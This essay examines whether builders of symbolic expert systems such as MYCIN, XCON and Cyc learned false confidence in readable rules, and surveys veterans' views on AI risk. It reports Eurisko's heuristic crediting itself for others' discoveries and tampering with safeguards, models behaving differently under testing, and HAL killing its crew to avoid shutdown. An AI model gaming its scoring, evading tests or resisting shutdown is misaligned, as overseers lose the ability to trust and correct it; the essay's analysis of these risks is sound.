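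A doctor using MYCIN could type WHY or HOW in response to any question. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) gives an example in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and the program displays RULE037, noting that it has already established the organism's stain, shape and use of oxygen. Under the rule, if those conditions hold and the infection did not come from the hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. The doctor types WHY again and learns that another rule, RULE003, uses the family to work out the organism's identity. HOW shows where an established fact came from. For the organism's use of oxygen, MYCIN cites RULE027, and for the Gram stain, it cites the doctor's own answer to question 11.

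MYCIN could also explain why it had not reached a conclusion. In van Melle's example, a doctor asks why it ruled out streptococcus, and it shows the rule that could have identified streptococcus and the condition that failed.

MYCIN could not interpret one part of itself, the code of its inference engine, so programmers wrote a separate routine for each type of question and built their knowledge of the engine into these routines. The resulting explanations directly recorded which rules had succeeded or failed, but they relied on the programmers to describe accurately how the engine worked.

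### Adding up uncertain evidence

The rules' strengths are certainty factors, numbers from −1 to 1 that express how much a piece of evidence should raise or lower belief in a conclusion. When a rule's conditions are uncertain, the engine multiplies the certainty of the least certain condition by the rule's factor. If the doctor is 0.7 sure that the organism is anaerobic, RULE036 supports *Bacteroides* at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

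Two rules can support the same conclusion. If both factors are positive, the engine combines them like this:

combined = CF1 + CF2 × (1 − CF1)

With factors of 0.6 and 0.5, the result is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The first rule leaves a gap of 0.4 below certainty, and the second closes half of it. The order of the rules doesn't affect the result. A third rule at 0.5 would raise the total to 0.9, and no number of such rules would bring it to 1.

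A doctor could check all of this with a pencil, which is a large part of why MYCIN seemed so transparent.

### How good the advice was

The best-known test of MYCIN's advice is a blinded comparison with doctors, reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979). A physician unfamiliar with the program's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis. For each case the researchers collected ten prescriptions, one each from MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student, plus the treatment the patient had actually received. Eight meningitis experts from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a computer.

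| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most evaluators (of 10) | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
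| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%. MYCIN beat the best of them by two ratings out of 80, which is too small a lead to show that MYCIN was better, but its performance was clearly in the specialists' range. Yu and colleagues name the small number of cases as the study's main limitation. They also say that tests on several hundred other cases confirmed the program's competence.

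The evaluators saw only the prescriptions, so the study did not test whether MYCIN's explanations were good. Still, MYCIN's builders had a program that they could question rule by rule and that performed about as well as specialists. Van Melle wrote that people could add, delete or modify individual rules "without drastically affecting the overall performance of the system". Anyone who knew only this much would have had good reason to be confident in legibility.

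### Rules without their reasons

William Clancey, one of MYCIN's programmers, tried to use its rules to teach medical students. If the rules held the specialists' knowledge in readable form, a tutoring program could pass it on. Clancey built such a program, GUIDON, and was surprised by how little MYCIN's explanations could help a student. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) describes what the rules lacked.

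The rules did not include the reasons behind them. One MYCIN rule is not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. The drug binds to growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth, but the program contains neither fact. A doctor who knows the reason also knows when to break the rule, for example when the infection might kill the child and discoloured teeth no longer matter. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls puzzling over this rule in 1975, soon after joining the project: "I knew what all the words meant", but not why the rule was correct. Wallis and Shortliffe make the same criticism of a rule that pairs two antibiotics without mentioning that they work better together.

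The program's strategy was also hard to see in its rules. A rule about alcoholic patients first checked that the patient was over 17, though age has no bearing on the bacteria in question. The rule's author added the condition so that MYCIN would not ask whether a child drank, but it looked just like the medical conditions around it. In other rules, the order of the conditions determined which question MYCIN pursued first, but the program did not record why they were in that order. When several rules served the same goal, MYCIN tried them in numerical order, which was the order in which people had typed them in. A student might want to know why the program asked about one risk factor before another, but often there would have been no reason beyond this order.

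Even the certainty factors were ambiguous. Clancey found that in rules about causes, they generally combined how likely a cause was with how important it was to consider when choosing a treatment. A reader who saw 0.4 could not tell whether an organism was fairly likely, or unlikely but too dangerous to ignore.

Clancey needed many hours with MYCIN's original authors to work out what they had meant when he rebuilt its rule base in NEOMYCIN, a new system with an explicit strategy. He needed their help even though MYCIN had about 500 rules and could print all of them in English. By 1978, Clancey recalls, work on the project was already moving away from the view that rules could be changed independently and towards treating a knowledge base as a coherent whole.

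Part of the problem lay with the experts. When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, they very often could not, or did so only slowly and tentatively. MYCIN also performed well without the knowledge that justified its rules. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) distinguish a "low road" to building such systems, which aims at efficient performance on one task, from a "high road", which represents a subject fully enough to serve more than one purpose. Clancey discovered how far MYCIN was from the high road only when he tried to use it for a second purpose. Builders who never tried this may not have noticed how much their rules left out.

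### An assumption hidden in the arithmetic

MYCIN's designers adopted certainty factors partly to avoid the unrealistic assumptions of the probability models then in use. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (Heckerman, 1986) showed that certainty factors also required strong assumptions.

The argument starts from the likelihood ratio, the number of times more probable a piece of evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For evidence in favour of a hypothesis, a certainty factor can stand for this ratio:

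CF = (ratio − 1) / ratio

A factor of 0.6 corresponds to a ratio of 2.5, and a factor of 0.5 to a ratio of 2. Probability theory combines independent pieces of evidence by multiplying their ratios, which gives 5, and converting 5 back gives 4/5, or 0.8, the same as MYCIN's answer. But multiplying is correct only if the two pieces of evidence are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. MYCIN's engine relied on that assumption every time it combined two rules, but nobody who wrote a rule had to state it.

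The assumption often fails. Heckerman's later article, *The Certainty-Factor Model*, gives the example of radio, television and newspaper reports that the Chernobyl disaster killed thousands of people. If each report supports the claim at 0.6, the engine combines them to 0.936. But if all three outlets relied on the same telephone interview, their reports are worth little more than one, and the answer should be close to 0.6. A rule trace would list three rules, each reasonable on its own, so an engineer who checked them one by one would find nothing to correct.

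Heckerman's other main example is a burglar alarm that an earthquake can also set off. In three rules, a radio report is evidence of an earthquake (0.9998), an earthquake is evidence of an alarm (0.95) and an alarm is evidence of a burglary (0.99). Multiplying these numbers makes the radio report evidence of a burglary at about 0.94. But the earthquake explains the alarm and makes a burglary less likely. Adding a rule that earthquakes count against burglary doesn't solve the problem, because the new rule also applies when no alarm has gone off. An accurate rule base would need one rule for every combination of observations, or 8 rules for three yes-or-no observations and 1,024 for ten.

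The independence condition is almost impossible to meet for a program that has to choose among several organisms. "Not *Bacteroides*" covers many different bacteria. Among these, a clue that makes one more likely also changes what the next clue will probably be, so the clues are not independent.

Heckerman traces all of this to the belief that uncertain rules are modular, so people can add them to a program one at a time, as they can with logical rules. Certainty factors date from the mid-1970s and became the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems, so many builders used them for years before anyone set out precisely what they assumed. MYCIN's ratings suggest that the flaw did not ruin its advice, perhaps because a choice between a few antibiotics does not depend on exact numbers. The flaw matters for the carry-over claim because it lay in how the numbers combined, even though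 every number was visible.

### Thousands of rules, half of them changing

Digital Equipment Corporation depended every day on XCON, an expert system that configured computer orders. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that over seven years it had grown to 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year, or roughly a dozen every working day. They describe XCON's performance as satisfactory, but the program was becoming more and more difficult to change. Digital developed a new rule language, RIME, and began rewriting XCON in it.

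Wright (1993) cites a similar estimate from Digital, that 40% to 50% of XCON's product knowledge changed each year, and calls the effort of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid the program's most serious drawback. Much of the change therefore came from the company's catalogue, and any program doing the same job would have had to keep up with it. XCON's design added to the work. When several rules matched the same situation, its engine selected one to apply, so adding a rule could stop an existing, unchanged rule from being applied.

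The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of rules. Five hundred rules form about 125,000 pairs, while 6,200 form about 19 million. In most pairs, the two rules never affect each other, but the maintainer has to know in which pairs they do. An engineer at Digital could read any single rule in XCON and still be unable to predict the effect of editing it.

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, had described this condition in general terms in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In a chapter on incomprehensible programs, he argued that teams build large systems piece by piece over years. By the time an organization depends on such a system, many of its programmers have left and nobody understands the whole. The staff can only patch it, and each patch makes it harder to understand. Weizenbaum made an exception for programs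 that rest on a well-developed theory, including Dendral, a forerunner of MYCIN that interpreted chemical data. When such a program misbehaves, its makers can compare what it did with what the theory requires. MYCIN and XCON had less theory to be checked against. Clancey describes most of MYCIN's causal rules as medical complications that no one could easily express as physiological processes, and XCON's rules described one manufacturer's products.

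### Eurisko's shortcut

MYCIN and XCON used only rules that people gave them, but Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, from the early 1980s, wrote some of its own. It used heuristics, rules of thumb for finding interesting ideas, which could modify other heuristics and create new ones. Eurisko gave each heuristic a numerical worth, raised it when the heuristic contributed to a valuable discovery, and used heuristics with a higher worth more often.

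Lenat reported that one of the first heuristics Eurisko produced quickly reached nearly the highest possible score. After monitoring it closely, he found that whenever another part of the program made a valuable discovery, the heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers without having contributed anything. This was hard to prevent because the heuristics could alter almost any of Eurisko's code, including any safeguards Lenat added. He solved the problem by putting a small part of the program where the heuristics could not modify it.

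This is the same kind of failure as reward hacking in neural networks, but it occurred in an entirely symbolic program. It suggests that MYCIN stayed within its designers' intentions because its rules were fixed, and that readable rules alone would not have kept it there. Readability did help with the diagnosis, since Lenat could read the offending heuristic once he knew where to look. The case is a single anecdote from Lenat, who wrote the program, and few people ever worked on systems like Eurisko. It shows that someone trained in symbolic AI could have met the problem forty years ago, but it isn't evidence that many did.

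### Michie's human window

Donald Michie, who founded AI research at Edinburgh, concluded from work on chess that a program can be correct and symbolic but still useless to the people who have to supervise it. A program can play a chess endgame perfectly by looking up the best move for each position in an enormous table, and a short program can do it by searching all the possible continuations. People can't follow either method, because the table is too large to remember and the search takes too many steps to carry out mentally. Michie called the region between these extremes the "human window". A program falls within it if it uses concepts that people can hold in mind and works in few enough steps for them to check.

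Explicit rules could still be too hard for people to understand. In Michie's circle, Ross Quinlan developed a method that learned decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no tests, from examples of chess endgame positions. The trees classified positions accurately, but chess experts could not understand them. Alen Shapiro and Tim Niblett then had an expert divide the problem into smaller ones and ran the learning method on each, which produced trees that people could follow.

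Michie wanted this to be a design requirement wherever a failure could be dangerous, as in air traffic control or nuclear power. A 1983 report that Danny Kopec and Michie wrote for the European Commission warned that a mismatch between machine representations and human concepts was dangerous. Michie is therefore a clear counterexample to the idea that work on symbolic AI made people complacent about opacity. It is harder to say whether such worries were proportionate. People who think that experience with expert systems leads to overstating the risks of neural networks could also cite Michie, as someone who would have rejected a reliable system because nobody could follow it.

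### What the builders took knowledge to be

Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist who began fieldwork in American expert-systems laboratories in 1986, offers an explanation of why builders kept describing their hard-to-understand rule bases as transparent. *Engineering Knowledge* (1993) reported that knowledge engineers, who interviewed specialists and wrote the rules, treated knowledge as something definite that a specialist carried around and could put into words. They relied mainly on interviews and seldom watched the specialists at work, although anthropologists have long known that what people say they do differs from what they do. The programs therefore tended to leave out habits that nobody thought to mention and knowledge that a group shared but no single member could state.

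On this view of knowledge, a printed list of rules shows what the system knows, and anyone who can read it understands the system. Forsythe connected the missing background knowledge to expert systems' familiar tendency to fail abruptly on cases slightly outside their subject.

Clancey's recollections support Forsythe's account. As a young programmer, Clancey labelled a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", and took more than a decade to conclude that the rules were only the team's representations of what three doctors knew. Clancey wrote that, in the earlier outlook, knowledge engineers "are like priests" who receive the word from the experts and pass it down to ordinary people. By 1993 Clancey thought that a "glass box" design is transparent only relative to the practices of a particular community. An infectious-disease specialist could understand a MYCIN rule because the specialist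 already knew the reasons behind it.

Forsythe studied a few laboratories and did not ask about neural networks. The fieldwork is good evidence that the confidence existed while people were building expert systems, but it can't show how long that confidence lasted.

### Confidence, or the experience of losing it

The work could teach either lesson, depending on what a person did and for how long. Someone who wrote a few hundred rules, read the program's explanations of its conclusions and then moved on would have seen that readable rules made the program understandable. Maintaining XCON in 1987 would have taught the same person that you can read every line of a system and still not know what a change will do. An engineer with that experience would hardly be surprised that fixing one fault in a neural network can cause another. Most of the evidence for the second lesson comes from researchers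 who examined their systems unusually closely and published what they found. The many engineers who built small expert systems for companies in the 1980s left few such accounts, and they may have remained confident that readable rules make a system understandable.

Years of experience with rule-based systems is therefore too crude a measure to test the carry-over claim. A survey would have to ask what people built, how large it became and whether they had to maintain it.

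Even those who lost confidence may have learned something that misleads them about neural networks. In nearly all of these cases, somebody recovered the missing understanding. Clancey asked the rules' authors what they had meant. Heckerman recommended belief networks, also called Bayesian networks, which state dependencies openly. Digital started rewriting XCON, and an expert helped Shapiro and Niblett break an unreadable tree into readable parts. A neural network has no author to go back to, but people with this experience could naturally conclude that opacity is neglected maintenance, which takes a lot of work to fix but can be fixed by asking the people who know the reasons. None of these sources establishes that veterans reason this way, but it is a more plausible form of the understatement version than the idea that they remember their own programs as easy to understand.

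## What veterans of symbolic AI have said about the risk

Several well-known veterans of symbolic AI have published their views on the dangers of AI. These statements can serve as case reports that record each person's formative work, their judgment and the reason they gave for it. The reason matters most, because someone can spend years writing rules and then be calm or alarmed about neural networks for reasons that have nothing to do with rules.

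### Veterans who play down loss of control

Alan Bundy has spent his career at Edinburgh working on automated reasoning, in which programs prove theorems by explicit logical steps. He argued in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017) that the danger comes from machines that are too dumb, and that such machines threaten individual people but not humanity.

Bundy's main evidence was a list of successful systems that could each do only one thing. Deep Blue could play chess, Boss could drive a car, Watson could win a general-knowledge quiz and AlphaGo could beat a champion at Go. People who watch a program win at Go tend to assume it is clever in other ways too, so they expect it to work outside its narrow expertise. His examples of the resulting harm are a medical program given a case of a disease it cannot diagnose and a self-driving car that crashed in a situation its makers had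 not anticipated.

Expert systems were notorious for this kind of failure. Bundy does not mention them, but he appeals to experience, writing that he has "lived through too many AI hype cycles" to expect the latest one to succeed where earlier ones failed. He also draws on the campaign against the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's 1983 plan to destroy Soviet missiles from space. The system would have had to fire within seconds, leaving no time for a person to intervene. Bundy was one of many computer scientists who argued that the most likely outcome was a false alarm that started a nuclear war. A moonrise and a flock of geese had set off earlier warning systems, and only the people in charge could prevent a mistaken retaliation.

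Bundy, a veteran of symbolic AI, is wary of trusting software too much. He writes that the open-ended behaviour of AI systems makes them hard to verify, and he wants designers to build systems that explain their reasoning and warn users when a task lies outside their competence. His experience was a poorer guide to the range of tasks that learned models would come to handle. "Narrow" described the AI of 2016 fairly well, but a current language model uses one set of weights to write programs, translate and answer medical questions. Bundy also leaves out goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend. The warnings he recommends might still help, since these failures tend to appear when conditions differ from those in training.

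Jerry Kaplan comes closer to fitting the claim that experience with expert systems leads people to understate the risks of neural networks. He helped found Teknowledge, which sold expert systems in the 1980s. In his 2017 opinion piece, *Artificial Intelligence: Think Again*, he treats stories of robots running amok as stories about bad design, and writes that good products "don't go haywire unless we design them poorly". His example is HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001*, which kills its crewmates to avoid deactivation. Kaplan blames HAL's designers for failing to prioritize its goals properly.

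Kaplan's diagnosis of poor design would be right for a backward-chaining expert system, whose goals someone typed in, but it does not fit the CoinRun agent, whose reward was correct on every training level. Kaplan could reply that putting the coin in the same place every time was also poor design. But then "poor design" would cover anything that goes wrong, and a designer could no longer use the diagnosis to find the fault.

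Kaplan's proposed safeguards are sensible engineering. Autonomous systems would have a model of the environment they were built for and enter a "safe mode" when they left it. They would also have to pass certification exams, which he compares to crash tests. Unlike cars, current models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and could behave differently when tested, which weakens the comparison. Kaplan's article does not mention Teknowledge or expert systems, so the link between his early work and his diagnosis of HAL is an inference.

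Rodney Brooks is harder to classify because he became a graduate student in AI in January 1976, when symbolic methods dominated, but made his name in the 1980s with robots that reacted directly to their sensors and had no central symbolic model of the world. In an essay on seven mistakes people make when predicting the future of AI, Brooks (2017) rejected the idea that not sharing human values might lead a machine to harm humanity. He had in mind the thought experiment of an AI that turns all available matter into paper clips because its only goal is to make more of them. Brooks thinks no such program could exist, because one clever enough to subvert human society would also understand the problems it was causing.

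This argument confuses knowing about a harm with avoiding it. A model can accurately represent an action's consequences without having learned to give them any weight. Brooks does accept a minor version of the problem. He blames "poorly designed evaluation functions" when people who have just bought an airline ticket see advertisements for tickets to the same city. Like Kaplan, he looks for the fault in what the designers wrote down.

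Brooks's comments on mathematical proof, which come from experience with ordinary software, count against the claim that his view of AI risk carries over from a belief that software is easy to control. Some researchers hope to prove that an AI system's goals match those of people. Brooks calls this a vain hope, because large teams working for years cannot prove that hackers will never break into a program of 1,000 lines. He overstated the point, since engineers had already proved security properties of longer programs, but he clearly doesn't expect control to be easy. He just isn't alarmed by the lack of proof. He notes that people lived and worked for thousands of years with horses, which are strong and have desires of their own, without proving any theorem about them. The comparison is limited because a horse's abilities stay roughly constant from one generation to the next, while an AI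 model's do not.

Brooks's most general objection is to what he calls imagining magic. If someone handed Isaac Newton an iPhone, he would have no idea how it worked, so he could not guess its limits and might think it would run forever or turn lead into gold. Brooks thinks that people who argue from the powers of a future superintelligence are in Newton's position, and that nobody can refute them because they can always make the imagined machine more powerful. This is a fair criticism of arguments that rest on unlimited intelligence, but it has less force against findings about existing models, such as the experiments on blackmail and reward hacking.

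In 2017 Brooks said that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) praised the rapid evolution of coding assistants, but he still distrusts the underlying language models, which he says produce something that sounds like an answer. When he first used ChatGPT, to adapt a compiler for Apple's M1 chip, it gave him detailed instructions for calling library functions that did not exist. He proposes building mechanisms around the models to keep them "boxed in", which he expects to help more than further training. He also predicts that the useful models of the next ten years will be able to explain which data led to which outputs.

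Brooks's own products are an easy case for the containment argument. In mid-2026, he wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that anyone in a warehouse can take hold of one of his company's mobile robots and redirect it. Nobody can physically take hold of a coding assistant that runs commands on a distant server, so its developers have to anticipate what it might do.

Drew McDermott, of Yale, worked on planning and on the logic of common-sense reasoning. (John McDermott, who created XCON, is a different person.) In a well-known 1976 essay, Drew McDermott mocked colleagues who named parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" and then took the names as accurate descriptions. He gave his views on risk in a 2012 symposium about the singularity, the idea that intelligent machines will design still more intelligent ones until they far surpass people. The philosopher David Chalmers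 had argued that this was likely within centuries unless something prevented it. In *The Singularity*, his reply to the 26 contributions, Chalmers counts McDermott among about seven wholehearted sceptics.

McDermott's main objection was that if each generation of machines improves on the last by a smaller amount, the total improvement may have a limit. Gains of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, each half the one before, never add up to more than 20. Chalmers answered that his argument defined every step as at least some fixed size, so McDermott needed a reason to think steps of that size would stop. McDermott also objected that no method can be extended forever. Chalmers replied that a modest extension was enough to get from human-level AI to something better, and that his argument for the later steps did not rely on extending a method.

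McDermott raised a further objection, based on computational complexity. Most specialists believe that P, the class of problems a computer can solve efficiently, differs from NP, the class whose solutions it can check efficiently. That difference would limit what any program can do, however intelligent. Two defenders of the singularity idea replied that machines could still vastly outperform people, and McDermott told them he agreed.

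None of these reasons comes from building rule-based systems. McDermott also thought that environmental catastrophe, followed by nuclear war, was a more important topic than the singularity. Chalmers thought this was irrelevant, because even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it. McDermott died in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so his scepticism is poor evidence of how he would have judged today's language models.

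### Veterans who worry about opacity and unreliability

Douglas Lenat, who wrote Eurisko, spent the rest of his career on Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense by hand. Shortly before his death in August 2023, he and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of neural networks, completed *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023), which compares Cyc with language models. They argue that language models produce plausible text that is not necessarily correct, and that the models' results are unpredictable and uninterpretable. In one of their examples, a physician asked ChatGPT for the source of an unexpected answer and received a convincing reference to a journal article that did not exist.

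Of the cases here, Cyc has the clearest link to expert systems. It began with an engine that ran if-then rules in their style, and moved to a more expressive logical language by the late 1980s. Lenat and Marcus list sixteen abilities that a trustworthy general AI should have, and the first is explanation. A user should be able to keep asking "Why is that?" and get more basic reasons each time, down to first principles, with a source for every fact and rule. MYCIN's WHY command did a small part of this in the 1970s. Cyc records every step behind each of its arguments. Lenat and Marcus think language models cannot do this and are therefore unsuitable for uses such as medical decisions.

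Their background served them well on that point, as the later hint tests on chains of thought confirmed. However, their description of Cyc also shows that problems can go unnoticed in a readable system. Over four decades, Cyc's team spent about 2,000 person-years writing tens of millions of statements and rules. To answer questions quickly, Cyc used more than 1,100 specialized reasoning modules and kept a general theorem prover as a last resort. Lenat writes in a footnote that the theorem prover had run out of time on more than a million queries in a row. When the team looked further back, they found that this had been going on for decades. They switched it off, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran slightly faster. Reading traces would not have exposed the problem, because a trace lists the steps that led to an answer and the theorem prover never produced one.

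A conclusion can also be false even when its trace is complete. Most of Cyc's rules, such as "people love their children", hold only by default, and Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that a long chain of such rules can lead to an error. They mention that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If each step had a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole argument would be right only about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). Cyc reduces this problem by collecting arguments for and against each answer and preferring the more specific ones.

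Some of Lenat and Marcus's proposed remedies reflect habits that suit rules better than networks. They suggest that an improved Cyc could check a language model's training text and remove false statements so that the model never learns them. This assumes that faults in the model correspond to faulty sentences in the data. Engels and Nanda's later results on filtering cast doubt on that assumption, although they studied traits such as confusion about the date rather than false beliefs.

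Lenat and Marcus also want an AI to follow a core of ethical principles that everyone it affects can inspect. Cyc's reasoning modules apply a principle as a written statement, whereas a neural network can only be trained on it. None of the sixteen requirements concerns a system that cheats on its own scoring, even though Lenat had caught Eurisko doing this forty years earlier. Lenat also had a commercial interest in the comparison, since he ran the company that developed Cyc.

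Subbarao Kambhampati, of Arizona State University, works on automated planning, in which programs search for a sequence of actions that achieves a stated goal. His 2021 essay on tacit knowledge starts from the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation that people know more than they can tell. Most people can recognize a face, for example, but cannot explain how they do it. Early AI did well on tasks that people could explain and badly on tasks they could not, but learning from data has made the latter feasible. Kambhampati complains that researchers now use data even to teach machines things that people could simply tell them, which makes the resulting systems needlessly hard to inspect and instruct.

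Experience with symbolic methods seems to have improved Kambhampati's judgment of chains of thought. In 2025, he and his colleagues trained small models on the step-by-step records of A*, a classical search procedure. A program can check each step of such a record, which nobody can do for ordinary written reasoning. They found that models could reach correct solutions through invalid steps, and argued that people should stop treating this intermediate text as a record of thought. The same experience could lead another veteran to trust a chain of thought as if it were a rule trace.

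### Veterans who became worried or asked for better evidence

Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, publicly changed his mind about how soon machines might match human thought. His research group at Indiana University wrote programs that made analogies, using methods that were neither conventional rules nor neural networks. For years he considered such machines very distant, and as late as 2022 he was publishing examples of absurd answers from the language model GPT-3. In an interview in the summer of 2023, he said that progress in language models had overturned some of his deepest beliefs, and that AI might soon far surpass humanity. He found the prospect depressing and thought about it every day.

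Part of Hofstadter's shock came from his own theory of the mind. He had long argued that thinking depends on loops, in which a system's activity feeds back on itself. A language model computes each token in a single pass from its first layer to its last, and he had not expected anything like thought to come from that. His earlier confidence therefore rested on a theory that led him to underestimate neural networks, but builders of expert systems did not generally share that theory.

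Stuart Russell used logic to analyse reasoning by analogy in his doctoral research at Stanford in the 1980s. He has warned about loss of control over AI for more than a decade. His main argument is that a machine with a fixed objective may do great harm if the objective leaves out something people care about.

Eric Horvitz, now Microsoft's chief scientific officer, worked with David Heckerman at Stanford in the 1980s on the faults of certainty factors and on expert systems that used probability instead. As president of the main American AI association, he convened a panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008, and he later established a hundred-year study of the subject at Stanford. He said in 2015 that he did not think humans would lose control of AI, so although people often count him among those who were worried early, his concern is better described as a wish to study the possibility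 before dismissing it.

Thomas Dietterich studied at Stanford under Bruce Buchanan, one of the leaders of the MYCIN project, before becoming a pioneer of machine learning. He and Horvitz wrote an article on AI risk in 2015. Bundy read it as playing down fears of superintelligence while listing several real threats, all of which he attributed to AI being too dumb. Dietterich's later position is mostly about method, and his reasoning does not depend on whether a system uses rules or neural networks. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Dietterich, who had declined to answer a large survey of AI researchers, wants funding for careful research into each risk and benefit, followed by policies to reduce the risks that matter. He thinks that asking "How much should we worry?" is a distraction from this work.

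### Background against judgment

For comparison, the three pioneers of neural networks introduced earlier disagree about the risk. Hinton left Google in 2023 over fears about the future of AI, and Bengio began to warn of catastrophic risks at about the same time. LeCun considers such fears far-fetched and has argued about them publicly with Russell.

| Person | Formative work | Judgment | Does the stated reason draw on symbolic AI? |
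|---|---|---|---|
| Bundy | Automated theorem proving | The danger is narrow systems used outside their scope | Partly, through past hype cycles |
| Kaplan | Commercial expert systems | Machines go wrong only if people design them badly | He doesn't say |
| Brooks | Symbolic AI, then robots without symbolic models | Fears of misaligned AI are mistaken; language models need boxing in | Partly, through the limits of software proofs |
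| McDermott | Planning and logic | An intelligence explosion is unlikely | No |
| Lenat | Eurisko and Cyc | Language models are untrustworthy without explicit knowledge | Yes |
| Kambhampati | Automated planning | Learned systems are needlessly hard to inspect | Yes |
| Hofstadter | Programs that make analogies | AI may soon leave humanity far behind | No, it draws on his own theory of mind |
| Horvitz | Probabilistic expert systems | Loss of control is unlikely but deserves study | Not clearly |
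| Russell | Logic and learning | Loss of control is a serious danger | Possibly, in its picture of a written objective |
| Dietterich | Stanford AI, then machine learning | Each risk needs careful analysis | No |
| Hinton | Neural networks | Serious danger | Comparison |
| Bengio | Neural networks | Serious danger | Comparison |
| LeCun | Neural networks | Fears of loss of control are far-fetched | Comparison |

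Two of the ten veterans, Hofstadter and Russell, are alarmed about loss of control, compared with two of the three neural-network pioneers. These numbers are far too small to support the understatement version, even though the difference is in the direction it predicts. If the four alarmed people were chosen at random from these thirteen, at least two would be pioneers about one time in five. Counting Horvitz as alarmed raises this to nearly one in three. The pioneers also disagree with each other despite having similar training, so a background in neural networks does not determine anyone's opinion either.

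The dates of these statements may explain the disagreement better than the speakers' backgrounds. The four veterans who played down loss of control made the statements described here in 2012 and 2017, when no language model could hold a long conversation or write a useful program. Hofstadter and Hinton, who came from very different traditions, became alarmed within months of each other in 2023, after the same advances. A fair comparison would use statements from the same year, but Brooks is the only one of the four sceptics with a recent statement here. In his latest writing, he concentrates on unreliable answers and how to contain them.

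All thirteen are also famous, and magazines and interviewers seek out people with strong opinions. An engineer who maintained a bank's rule base for twenty years and is mildly concerned about chatbots has no reason to publish an essay about it. There are many more such people than there are authors in the table, and the carry-over claim applies to them too.

The reasons in the table may not be what produced the judgments, since people often reach a view first and then look for arguments. One test is whether someone's view changes when an argument for it weakens. Bundy's case rested heavily on the narrowness of AI systems, and language models are much less narrow. If he became more worried as models became more general, narrowness was probably his real reason, but if his view stayed the same, he had some other basis for it. An interviewer could ask him whether his view changed, and could ask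 Kaplan whether HAL reminded him of anything at Teknowledge.

### How training limited what Agre could see

When researchers publish their reasons for a view, they leave out whatever they never noticed. Philip Agre, who completed a doctorate at MIT's AI laboratory in 1988 and later became a social scientist, wrote the most detailed account of such a blind spot. In a 1997 memoir, he describes how his training in AI limited what he could think.

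Early in graduate school, Agre spent much of his time trying and failing to do something original. Every topic seemed to lead to a few technical solutions that someone had already published. When he looked at how a program might learn a concept from examples, he kept returning to the idea that all possible definitions of a concept form a single mathematical structure and that learning means moving around in it. Years later he could see that this idea was unavoidable only for someone who shared the field's assumptions about concepts and evidence, which he had no means of questioning at the time. He got little from philosophy or sociology because he read every text as if it described the workings of a machine.

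He blames how AI researchers used words. "Planning" had a precise meaning, building a symbolic structure and then carrying it out much as a computer runs a program, and a loose meaning that covered any orderly behaviour. When a critic doubted that people live by plans in the precise sense, researchers heard a claim that human behaviour has no order at all, which seemed absurd. If someone wrote a program on other principles, colleagues would say they could call that planning too, so it was nothing new.

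The word "goal" could cause the same trouble with learned models. In a symbolic planner, the goal is an entry that a programmer can point to. A veteran who hears that a neural network has acquired an unintended goal might look for such an entry, find none and dismiss the claim, even though Shah and colleagues use the word only to describe behaviour. This extension of Agre's account is a guess, since his memoir is not about neural networks or the risks of AI.

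The problem Agre describes may not be limited to symbolic AI, either. He thought the field was committed above all to turning every idea into a formal mechanism and showing that it works, and he saw symbolic programming as secondary. Masis (2025), in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, likewise presents him as a critic of AI as a whole, who wanted researchers to see it as a mathematical form of philosophy, shaped by the metaphors and assumptions of its time. Neural-network researchers also have to show that their systems work, and may have blind spots too. If so, Agre's experience explains how training can narrow a person's judgment but gives no reason to expect veterans of symbolic AI to judge worse than neural-network researchers.

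Agre moved away from the assumptions of conventional AI slowly, helped by a fellowship that left him time to read. He filled notebooks with small events from his own life, such as cutlery slipping into the waste disposal while he washed the dishes, and became convinced that routine activity depends more on responding to a familiar world than on carrying out plans. His fellow student David Chapman, with some help from Agre, then wrote Pengi, a program that played a video game by improvising from moment to moment and was meant as an alternative to planning. Only after several years did Agre recognize that Pengi still had a view of its whole world from above, as conventional AI programs did. One of the field's assumptions had remained in his own work while he argued against them, which suggests that veterans' own reports of whether they have given up the habits of rule-based programming would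 not be reliable.

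## Public debates between symbolic and neural-network researchers

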